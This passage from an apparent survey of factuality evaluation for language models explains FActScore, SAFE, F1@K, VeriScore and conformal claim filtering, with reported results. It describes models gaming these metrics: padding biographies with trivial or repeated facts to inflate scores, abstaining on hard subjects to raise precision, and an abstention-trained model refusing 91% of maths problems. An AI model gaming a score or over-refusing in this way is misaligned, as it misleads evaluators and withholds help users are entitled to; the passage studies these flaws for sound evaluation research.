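Transfer failed most in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B originally got 83% right on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After R-Tuning on CRAG, it abstained on 91% of the problems and got 2% right. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG's short answers also cut accuracy, to 16%, so the abstention labels were not the only cause. With the three-way reward, the model abstained on 3% of the problems and got 85% right.

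## FActScore: checking biographies fact by fact

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) graded biographies one atomic fact at a time, because a single sentence can be partly true. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts it did not. Someone grading whole sentences would have to mark all these mixed sentences wrong or use a grade such as "partly right", which graders apply differently.

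The FActScore of a text is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports. The score therefore measures support from that source, not truth. Min and colleagues defined it this way because sources sometimes conflict and users trust different ones.

FActScore uses biographies because they consist mostly of specific claims, such as dates and job titles, rather than opinions. Biographies also let researchers vary the subject's country, profession and fame. Wikipedia was a suitable source because it covers people fairly well and rarely contradicts itself.

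### From a biography to a score

The original procedure relied on human graders:

1. Choose people who have a Wikipedia article. Min and colleagues sampled 183, spread over 20 groups (five levels of fame in each of four world regions).
2. Give the model the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by the person's name, and set aside any reply that abstains.
3. Split each biography into atomic facts. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote a first draft of the list, and people corrected it.
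4. Have other people check each fact against the English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
5. Work out the supported share for each biography, then average the shares.

If a biography *y* has *N* atomic facts and the source supports *S* of them, its score is

*f*(*y*) = *S* / *N*

and the model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the biographies it wrote. Every fact has the same weight, so a wrong birthplace costs no more than a wrong film credit.

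One biography in the study was about the performer Ylona Garcia. A sentence in it named three television programmes that she had appeared in. Suppose that this sentence were the whole biography. The graders' labels were:

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in several TV shows | supported |
| She was in *ASAP* | supported |
| The letters stand for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | supported |
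| *ASAP* is a TV show | supported |
| She was in *Wansapanataym Presents* | not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a TV show | irrelevant |
| She was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | irrelevant |

The score is 4/8, or 50%. The two irrelevant facts are true, but they matter only if Garcia was in those programmes. They stay in the total, so they lower the score just as unsupported facts do.

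### What human graders found in 2023

The graders checked biographies from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. All three systems are now long out of date. PerplexityAI could search the web, so its test was not closed-book. In this table, the four columns from "Supported" to "Abstained" divide up each system's output, counting an abstention as one whole biography:

| System | Facts per biography | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | FActScore |
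|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia article. It lost more points to irrelevant facts than to unsupported ones, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant facts, its score would have been about 85%.

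Min and colleagues also read 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. For example, PerplexityAI described the baseball player Eric Hacker as the league's pitcher of the year, when he had been pitcher of the week. Another seven were claims that the person's Wikipedia article would have mentioned if true, such as a part in a well-known film. Five were opinions, some of them copied from Wikipedia, and three were grading mistakes. PerplexityAI's citations did not help to identify errors, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one.

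Scores fell steeply for less famous people. ChatGPT's dropped from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar pattern for trivia questions. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even with web search. Because the sample gives obscure people as much weight as famous ones, a model's FActScore is probably lower than its precision on the people users usually ask about.

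Facts were also less reliable later in a biography. Nationality and profession, which training text mentions often, tend to come first. An early mistake can also lead to others, as when a model gives someone the wrong profession and then describes a career in it. Short-answer tests can't detect errors caused by earlier ones.

### What dropping the abstentions does

Overall, 50.0% of ChatGPT's output was supported. Leaving out the 14.2% that were abstentions gives a FActScore of 50.0 / 85.8, or 58.3%. FActScore is therefore the long-text version of precision on attempted questions, while the 50.0% is closer to accuracy.

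Excluding abstentions from the average affects how the systems compare. ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT is 15.8 points by FActScore but only 7.7 points if abstentions count as zero, because InstructGPT almost never abstained. A model can also raise its score by declining the hardest names. If it scores 80% on a famous person and 16% on an obscure one, its average is 48%, but declining to write about the obscure person raises that to 80%.

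Declining to write a biography may well be the right choice when only 16% of its facts would be supported, but FActScore doesn't reflect the abstention rate or the average number of facts per biography. Min and colleagues recommend reporting both alongside the score.

### The automatic version

Human grading cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into atomic facts. For each fact, a search program picks the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia article. A language model then receives the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?", and the fact counts as supported if the model answers "True". The automatic version has no label for irrelevant facts.

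Some versions add a word-by-word check. A second program hides each word of the fact in turn, measures how well Wikipedia passages predict the hidden word, and averages the results. The fact must pass both this check and the language model's. For example, Wikipedia describes the architect Samuel Oboh as Canadian, but the language model alone accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, probably because of his name. The word check rejected the claim.

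The table compares some of these versions with the human graders. Inst-LLaMA is a small open model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT, passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Inst-LLaMA, passages and word check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

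Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, but this holds only if the best checker is chosen separately for each system. With the word check, Inst-LLaMA's estimate differs from the human score by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and 9.9 points for PerplexityAI. Without it, the differences are 17.1 and 0.1 points. Someone testing a new model has no human score to compare against, so they can't tell which checker to use.

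Min and colleagues therefore suggest running two checkers, ChatGPT with passages and Inst-LLaMA with the word check. They scored 12 models on 500 more people with both. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 but differed greatly in level. PyPI's *FActScore* page, which documents the released software, lists GPT-4 at 73.1% with one checker and 59.9% with the other. GPT-4 ranks just above ChatGPT with the first and just below it with the second, and two other pairs of neighbouring models swap places. The scores can separate strong models from weak ones but can't reliably rank models a point or two apart, and scores from different checkers should not be compared.

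### Errors that cancel

A checker can get the average right while misjudging many individual facts. Suppose a set of biographies contains 100 facts, of which 60 are supported. Checker A accepts all 60, plus 10 unsupported facts. Checker B rejects 15 supported facts and accepts 15 unsupported ones.

| | Wrong labels | Estimated score | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 10 | 70% | 10 points |
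| Checker B | 30 | 60% | 0 points |

Checker B makes three times as many mistakes, but they cancel out. Something similar happened in the study. ChatGPT with passages was better than Inst-LLaMA with the word check at picking out the unsupported facts in ChatGPT's biographies. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that were unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that were flagged, were 80.2 and 70.5. But the ChatGPT checker's mistakes were mostly accepting facts it should have rejected, so its estimate was 6.8 points too high.

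Even random labels can look accurate by this measure. Accepting half of all facts at random gives a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score. A small error in the average therefore doesn't mean that the checker can identify which sentences to distrust.

### A penalty in the released code

The definition in the paper has no penalty for short biographies, but the released software applies one by default. According to the source code, available on uithub, a biography with *N* facts has its score multiplied by

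exp(1 − 10/*N*)

if *N* is below 10. The Garcia sentence has eight facts, so the multiplier is exp(−0.25), or 0.78, and its score falls from 50% to 39%. A biography with five facts keeps 37% of its score, and one with two facts keeps 2%. Ten facts correspond to about two sentences, so the penalty rarely affects ordinary biographies. It also does nothing to favour a full page over a short paragraph.

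The software reports the score with and without the penalty, and users can turn the penalty off. The script for reproducing the published results for the 12 models doesn't include the penalty. If a model gives very short replies, a paper reporting its FActScore therefore needs to specify which version it used.

By default, the FActScore software does not check for abstentions, so it may split an apology into "facts" and score them. Its general-purpose detector counts a reply as an abstention if it starts with "I'm sorry" or contains the words "provide more". It would miss "I don't know who that is", and it would discard a real biography that says a politician promised to provide more housing. The package's PyPI page advises users to write a detector for their own model.

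### Padding with easy facts

A model can also raise its FActScore by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is human, which would score 100%. To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to write either trivial facts or the same easy facts over and over.

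Their remedy, CORE, selects which facts to count before the checking starts. It gives each fact the weight

*w* = −ln *P*

where *P* is the probability that the fact is true given only statements that fit almost anyone in a biography, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A fact with *P* close to 1 has almost no weight, and a fact with *P* = 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. CORE then picks the set of facts with the greatest total weight in which no fact implies another. If a text says that Michael Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 and also that he was a pilot, only the more informative fact counts.

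| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without CORE, GPT-2 scores higher than an ordinary biography from a much better model by writing nothing informative. It scores badly when it repeats facts, probably because it needs at least one true fact to repeat. CORE removes the advantage of padding and lowers the ordinary biography's score by only about four points.

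Models that weren't trained to pad also add irrelevant material. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and versions of it trained to be more factual. They used VeriScore, a later relative of FActScore that checks claims against web search results. Among the versions that wrote at length, between 36% and 46% of biographies contained claims that were supported but did not address the prompt. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points. The true drop is probably smaller, because people agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

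### Two people with one name

Because FActScore checks each fact separately, it can miss errors in how the facts fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that combines facts about two men called Dick Hanley, one an American football player and the other a swimmer. The biography describes a person who doesn't exist, but it scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact in it.

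According to the paper, a fact's label should depend on whom the biography is about. A fact about the footballer's career is correct in his biography but wrong in the swimmer's. So a grader has to work out which man the text describes before checking its facts.

This fault can occur only if the checker can consult both men's articles. The version that Min and colleagues released searches only the article of the person named in the prompt, so it should reject most facts about a namesake. In a similar case, a system asked about John Estes described the actor William Estes instead, and the human graders labelled all the facts irrelevant. The problem is more serious for checkers that search all of Wikipedia or the whole web.

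### How finely to split a sentence

The score also depends on what counts as one fact. Alfred Hitchcock died in Bel-Air on 29 April 1980. Suppose that a biography gets the place and the day right but gives the year as 1981:

| Atomic facts | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Place and full date together | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Place; full date | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Place; day and month; year | 2 of 3 | 67% |

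*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) took the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models and split them into claims using several methods. The same biographies received different FActScores depending on the method. Some methods also produced claims that were not in the text. For example, one turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". Such claims mostly lowered the score.

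The paper proposes judging a splitting method by the number of extracted claims that the original sentence supports. This measure, DecompScore, ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography, with Min and colleagues' method at about 32. The highest-scoring method used a prompt with examples that the researchers had split by hand into very small claims. They also recommend dropping any claim that the sentence doesn't support before checking the rest against Wikipedia.

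Finer splitting does not always change the result. Jiang and colleagues scored Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies at 53.9% with this prompt and 54.0% with the original. A high DecompScore shows only that the list of claims is thorough, not that each claim deserves equal weight. Automatic splitting is also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

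### True facts that Wikipedia lacks

A true fact that is missing from Wikipedia counts against the model just as a false one does. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people and searched the rest of the web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that was listed on Google Books but not on Wikipedia. They concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information.

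Amatya and colleagues found a bigger effect in 2026 when they checked biography claims against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision was about 20 points lower with the article, and the ranking of the models changed. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web search results had supported.

For the original Llama-3.1-8B, this means about 35% of claims had support on the web and about 15% had support in the article. So roughly a quarter of the claims the article didn't support had support elsewhere. That is more than the 10% in Min and colleagues' sample, but their sample of 30 is too small to rule out a quarter.

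Using web search as the source reduces this problem. Jiang and colleagues scored the same Mistral-7B biographies with SAFE, a related method that uses search results, and got 61.7% instead of 54.0%. But the web contains more false statements and namesakes than a single Wikipedia article, so SAFE may have wrongly counted some of the additional facts as supported.

### How far judges agree

Min and colleagues had a tenth of the biographies graded by two people each. The two graders agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable facts. For example, Gerhard Fischer is famous as the inventor of the metal detector, but someone else had invented one decades earlier, so graders could reasonably differ on whether he was "an inventor".

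More recent models still disagree with people fairly often. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas et al., 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to judge biographies of people from the FActScore set. On 109 claims from English biographies, two people with web access agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, while the judge agreed with people 75.7% of the time. The claims came from only eight biographies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

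Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand. The two annotators agreed on 78%, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 between the annotators and 0.65 between VeriScore and the consensus.

VeriScore's mistakes were mostly in one direction. On claims where the annotators agreed, it was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates held generally, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true figure of about

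0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57

or 57%. This is a rough calculation, because it leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed. Still, it shows how far a strict checker can lower a score. The ChatGPT checker of 2023 had the opposite fault of accepting too much, so correcting for a judge's errors requires a new human check for each judge.

The choice of judge matters in other languages too. Kim, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) found in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* that models differ in how they extract and score facts, and that none gave consistent scores across languages.

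### Recent scores

Researchers still use this kind of test in 2026 but have changed many of the details. *It's All Training* (2026) asks models "What do you know about" a subject instead of requesting a biography, and uses DeepSeek-V3 to split the replies into facts and judge each one. It samples 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles used to create the SYNTH training set, and reports the number of facts next to the score. It calculates the margin of error from the number of subjects rather than the number of facts, because facts about the same subject tend to be right or wrong together.

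These are two recent results for small open models:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Amatya and colleagues | Srey and colleagues |
| Biographies | 490 | 50 |
| Judge | VeriScore, with web search | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Claims per biography | 27.6 | 12.7 |
| Supported or correct claims per biography | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| Reported precision | 35.1% | 41.3% |

The two papers calculate precision differently, so Qwen's higher figure can't be compared directly with Llama's. Llama's figure is an average over biographies, with zero for any reply that contains no claims, so abstentions lower it. Qwen's figure is the total number of correct claims divided by the total number of claims. Calculated that way, Llama's precision is 12.0 / 27.6, or 43%, slightly higher than Qwen's. The judges and the samples of people also differ, so these results don't show which model is more accurate.

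Srey and colleagues also asked Qwen for biographies in Hindi, and precision fell to 27.5%. The judge's verdicts matched people's at least as often on Hindi claims as on English ones, so the drop probably reflects worse biographies rather than worse judging. However, that check covered only 71 Hindi claims.

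## LongFact and the problem of what a long answer leaves out

A biography of three safe sentences can reach a factual precision of 100%. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with five versions of it trained to be more factual. One version, trained with very short reference answers, produced biographies that averaged 0.6 checkable claims, 0.4 of them supported. It had the highest precision of the six models, at 37.4%. The original model's precision was about two points lower, but its biographies averaged 12 supported claims.

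A test that also measured factual recall would have ranked the terse model last. But measuring recall requires a list of the facts the answer should have included, and no such list exists for most questions.

### LongFact and its checker

Jerry Wei and colleagues, a different group from the makers of SimpleQA, proposed a way around this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They also wanted to test more than biographies. Their question set, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, all written by GPT-4, and The Decoder reports that they used it to compare 13 models. Their automatic checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), works as follows:

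1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "Taylor Hackford directed the film" becomes "Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*".
3. It discards facts that have nothing to do with the question.
4. It sends Google several queries about each remaining fact, five by default.
5. It reads the results and decides whether they support the fact.

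The LongFact team tested SAFE on 16,011 facts that human annotators had labelled for FActScore. SAFE matched the annotators' labels on 72% of them. The team then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76, the annotators in 19 and neither in 5. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the facts and the annotators on about 23%, not counting facts on which both made the same mistake.

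The comparison was not quite fair to the annotators, because they had judged each fact against Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web. An annotator who followed the instructions perfectly could still be marked wrong. The team described SAFE's performance as "superhuman", though nobody had compared it with professional fact-checkers. In VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that "superhuman" may only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

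Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested SAFE more strictly in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 facts from biographies, and the majority label counted as correct. The researchers compared SAFE with FActScore's checker and with their own method, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only if Wikipedia does not support the fact.

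| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues think the surplus text sometimes interfered with the model's judgments. The LongFact team had reported a lower cost for SAFE of $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human annotation. SAFE is much cheaper than human annotation by either figure.

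### F1@K

To measure recall without a list of expected facts, the LongFact team replaced the list with a number, *K*. This is how many supported facts a reader is assumed to want. If an answer has *S* supported facts and *N* unsupported ones, then

precision: *P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall: *R* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. An answer with no supported facts scores 0. When *S* is at most *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*S* + *N* + *K*).

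Here are the scores of two hypothetical biographies for three values of *K*:

| | Short biography | Long biography |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts | 10 | 48 |
| Unsupported facts | 0 | 16 |
| Precision | 100% | 75% |
| F1@K, *K* = 64 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| F1@K, *K* = 26 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| F1@K, *K* = 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

With *K* = 64, the long biography scores much higher than the short one. That seems right for a reader who wants to learn about a life and can check anything important, but wrong for someone who will copy the text into an obituary, since a quarter of its statements lack support. Only the choice of *K* can reflect this difference between readers, and the short biography scores higher only if *K* is 13 or less.

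F1@K also sets a confidence threshold for each extra detail. While a text has fewer than *K* supported facts, adding a detail raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above *S* / (*S* + *N* + *K*), which is half the current score. For the long biography with *K* = 64, the threshold is 48/128, or 37.5%. The score can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 50%. To get a high F1@K, a model should therefore include many details that are more likely to be wrong than right. Once the text has *K* supported facts, recall stops rising, and another detail helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the text's average detail.

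Complete abstention does badly too. "I don't know" contains no supported facts, so it scores 0, the same as a page of falsehoods.

### Who chooses K

Evaluators choose *K*, usually based on the answers of the models they are testing. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to a given kind of prompt. This gave 26 for biographies, 32 for LongFact and 11 for a set of ordinary chatbot requests. *K* therefore reflects how much the models wrote, which may have little to do with how much a reader wants. It also changes when someone adds a model that writes longer answers. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

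Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer answers. In their results, for example, one version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 out of 100, while another wrote about nine and averaged 43.5. They attribute the second version's low score to its lower recall.

One response is to stop calculating recall. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls *K* a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims next to precision. Readers can then decide how many facts are enough, but they no longer have a single score for ranking models. Recall can be calculated without an arbitrary *K* when the task specifies which claims to include. In one test in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), the model must use every claim in a given set and add nothing else, so *K* is the number of claims in the set.

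### Statements that nobody can check

Answers to LongFact and similar tests can also contain sentences that are neither true nor false. For example, a model explaining why beetroot is red might compare a pigment to a superhero's cape. FActScore and SAFE are designed to split everything in an answer into facts, so the comparison may be treated as a fact and counted as unsupported.

Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. GPT-4's answers to fiction prompts yielded only 0.03 claims per sentence, compared with about two for biographies. The extraction model receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace "he" with a name as it extracts a claim, without SAFE's separate rewriting step.

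Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. However, Song and colleagues had asked the raters to pick the list with the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore aims for. The researchers also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. They argue that this check does more harm than good because it also removes verifiable claims.

Even verifiable claims can be hard to check. When people compared 320 of them with Google results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so for most of the claims it labels unsupported, the search found too little evidence. One example is the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the period,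 and Song and colleagues could not settle the matter themselves.

Splitting such claims further doesn't always help. A text might say that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the win and the reputation separately without learning whether the win strengthened the reputation. Claims like this are rare in biographies but common in explanations and histories, where a low VeriScore may therefore partly reflect the limits of the search.

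### Are longer answers less accurate?

If longer answers were much less accurate, F1@K would be wrong to reward length. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For 140 LongFact subjects that were not people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These drops are small. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography gives a reader roughly five times as many facts as a 100-word one. If its first 100 words are also as accurate as the short biography, about 89.5% of the added facts are true.

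The researchers tested three explanations for the drop. The first was that early errors cause later ones, as Min and colleagues had suggested. They altered the opening sentence of each biography, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the first sentence fell by 14 points, but in the rest of the biography it was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. A fact that followed an unsupported one was slightly more likely to be unsupported too, but the effect disappeared after one fact.

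Another possibility was that a model gets less accurate simply because it has already written a lot. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on each person's career after a section on another topic, and varied the earlier section from about 100 to 450 words. The career section's precision stayed between 92% and 93%.

That left the possibility that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on their career, precision was 86.0%. When it split each 400-word answer equally between the two topics, precision was 88.3%. Other pairs of topics gave similar gains. The total length was the same, so the difference came from how much the model had to write about each topic. All of these experiments used one model, and a model with less knowledge of its subjects might run out sooner.

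### Weighting what matters

Neither *K* nor a count of supported facts shows whether an answer covers the right things. A biography of a president could mention 26 true facts about his pets and receive full recall. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, go back to the idea of a list and have a language model build one from outside sources:

1. Retrieve documents about the subject, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact.
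2. Extract facts from the documents and merge duplicates.
3. Have a model judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the subject.
4. Check which of the facts the answer states or clearly implies.

A fact's importance is the sum of its two ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with equal weights in the main version. Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts. Suppose three facts have importances of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. An answer that covers the first two has a plain recall of 67% and a weighted recall of 3.5/4, or 88%. If it covers the last two instead, plain recall is still 67% but weighted recall is 50%.

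Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts, including 200 from LongFact. These are the unweighted results for three of the models:

| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 5.0% | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 9.1% | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% | 10.9% | 28.6% | 44.4% |

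They conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. This holds for biographies and for the third set of prompts, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Writing more also did little to cover more of the expected facts. Gemini wrote about 60 claims per LongFact answer and GPT-4o mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower.

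The biography scores are suspiciously low. Amatya and colleagues found web support for about 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's biography claims, compared with 8% here, so the retrieved passages probably lacked much of the evidence. The reference lists may also be too demanding. The instructions are to extract something new or unusual about the subject and avoid general statements. A single listed fact can combine an award, a role, a programme and a year, and an answer has to include them all to get credit. A recall of 5% therefore doesn't mean that a biography leaves out 95% of what a reader needs, though the scores can still help to compare models.

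Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the facts ranked most important more reliably than the full list, which suggests that models tend to leave out minor details rather than central ones. However, a language model produced the ranking, and it may rank facts in a similar way to the tested models. For the single top fact, salience predicted coverage better than relevance did, and relevance mattered more as the list grew.

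### Dropping doubtful claims

Leaving out a fact is a fault if the model knew it, but sensible abstention if the model would have got it wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to remove doubtful claims from an answer so that everything left is true with a chosen probability, such as 80%. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any confidence score into a guarantee by testing it on examples with known answers.

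The confidence score comes from repeated sampling. GPT-4 writes a biography and then five alternatives, and each claim in the original scores one point for every alternative that also contains it. To choose how many points a claim needs to stay in, the researchers have people label the claims in a set of calibration biographies, then find the lowest cut-off for each biography that removes every false claim.

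Suppose nine calibration biographies have safe cut-offs of 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. For an 80% guarantee, the method uses the eighth smallest, 4, so it keeps only the claims in a new biography that appear in at least four alternatives. If the new biography is the same kind as the other nine, its own safe cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the cut-off the method uses.

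The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless, because a poor score leads to a stricter cut-off and a shorter text. But it holds only on average over many biographies, so even within one group, good results on easy cases can offset errors on hard ones. A system calibrated on famous actors also offers no guarantee for obscure chemists.

About a quarter of GPT-4's original biographies of 50 people from the FActScore set were entirely true. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. One original biography described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as an activist and historian, with details of his party, his campaigns and his scholarship. The filtered version identifies him only as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933. On Natural Questions, where answers are shorter, filtering removed only about a quarter of the claims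 and raised the share of entirely true answers by about 15 points.

Such filtering can raise or lower F1@K, again depending on *K*. If a filter cut the long biography in the earlier example to 30 supported facts and two unsupported ones, its precision would rise from 75% to 94%. Its F1@K would rise from 0.86 to 0.97 with *K* = 26, but fall from 0.75 to 0.63 with *K* = 64.

Filtering can also leave behind a claim that makes no sense without one that was removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them, so the reader loses some precision but not the whole fact.

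Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, sample 20 complete answers and do not edit them. They multiply the confidence scores of the claims in each answer and reject answers whose product falls below a calibrated cut-off. The system then chooses at random, by weight, between the remaining answers and abstaining. Abstaining starts with 10% of the weight, and the 20 answers share the other 90% equally. If half the answers pass, they hold 45%, so the system abstains 10/55, or 18%, of the time. If none pass, it always abstains.

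They compared this with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on biographies by Llama-3.3-70B. Both methods met their accuracy targets. At high targets, the biographies that the new method produced contained more claims, and GPT-5.4, used as a judge, rated them more complete and helpful. But they were slightly less likely to be entirely true, and the new method refused to write about some people. When those refusals were included in the average, GPT-5.4 rated the filtered biographies higher. On mathematics problems, the new method did better even with refusals counted as incomplete, because a solution with a missing step is often useless.

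## Plot summaries and biographies as training targets

A filter removes doubtful claims after a model has written them, but training can teach the model not to write them. Labelling training questions with "I don't know" is not enough, because a good long answer keeps the details the model knows and leaves out the rest. Developers would need a custom target reply for each subject, which is expensive. In the second half of their paper, Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each reply the model writes.

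### The data and the reward

Llama 2 7B was trained to write biographies and to describe the plots of books and films. The plots came from WikiPlots, a collection of 112,936 stories from English Wikipedia articles with the word "plot" in a section heading. The biographies came from a similar collection called WikiBios.

| | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Write a biography for [name]." | "What is the premise of [title]?" |
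| Target reply | First sentence of the Wikipedia entry | First sentence of the Wikipedia entry |
| Training examples | 104,539 | 10,000 |
| Test examples | 5,000 | 4,795 |

With one-sentence targets, the replies are much shorter than the biographies in most other tests, but they still contain several facts each.

The model first went through ordinary fine-tuning on these targets. In the reinforcement learning that followed, each true fact in a reply earned 2 points, each false one lost 3, and omitting a fact earned nothing. The confidence threshold for including a fact was therefore 60%, as in the TriviaQA experiment where abstaining earned 0, but here it applied to each detail. This is stricter than the threshold under F1@K, which never exceeds 50%.

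FActScore was too slow and expensive to run throughout reinforcement learning, so Kang and colleagues used it to label 10,000 replies for each reward model and task. They used these labels to train one model to split a reply into atomic facts and another to predict whether each fact was true. Together, the two served as the reward model.

### How a reward model comes to overrate invented claims

The reward model also has gaps in its knowledge. According to the blind-guess hypothesis, it should score an unfamiliar claim by how often such claims were true in its training data, a frequency that depends on who wrote them.

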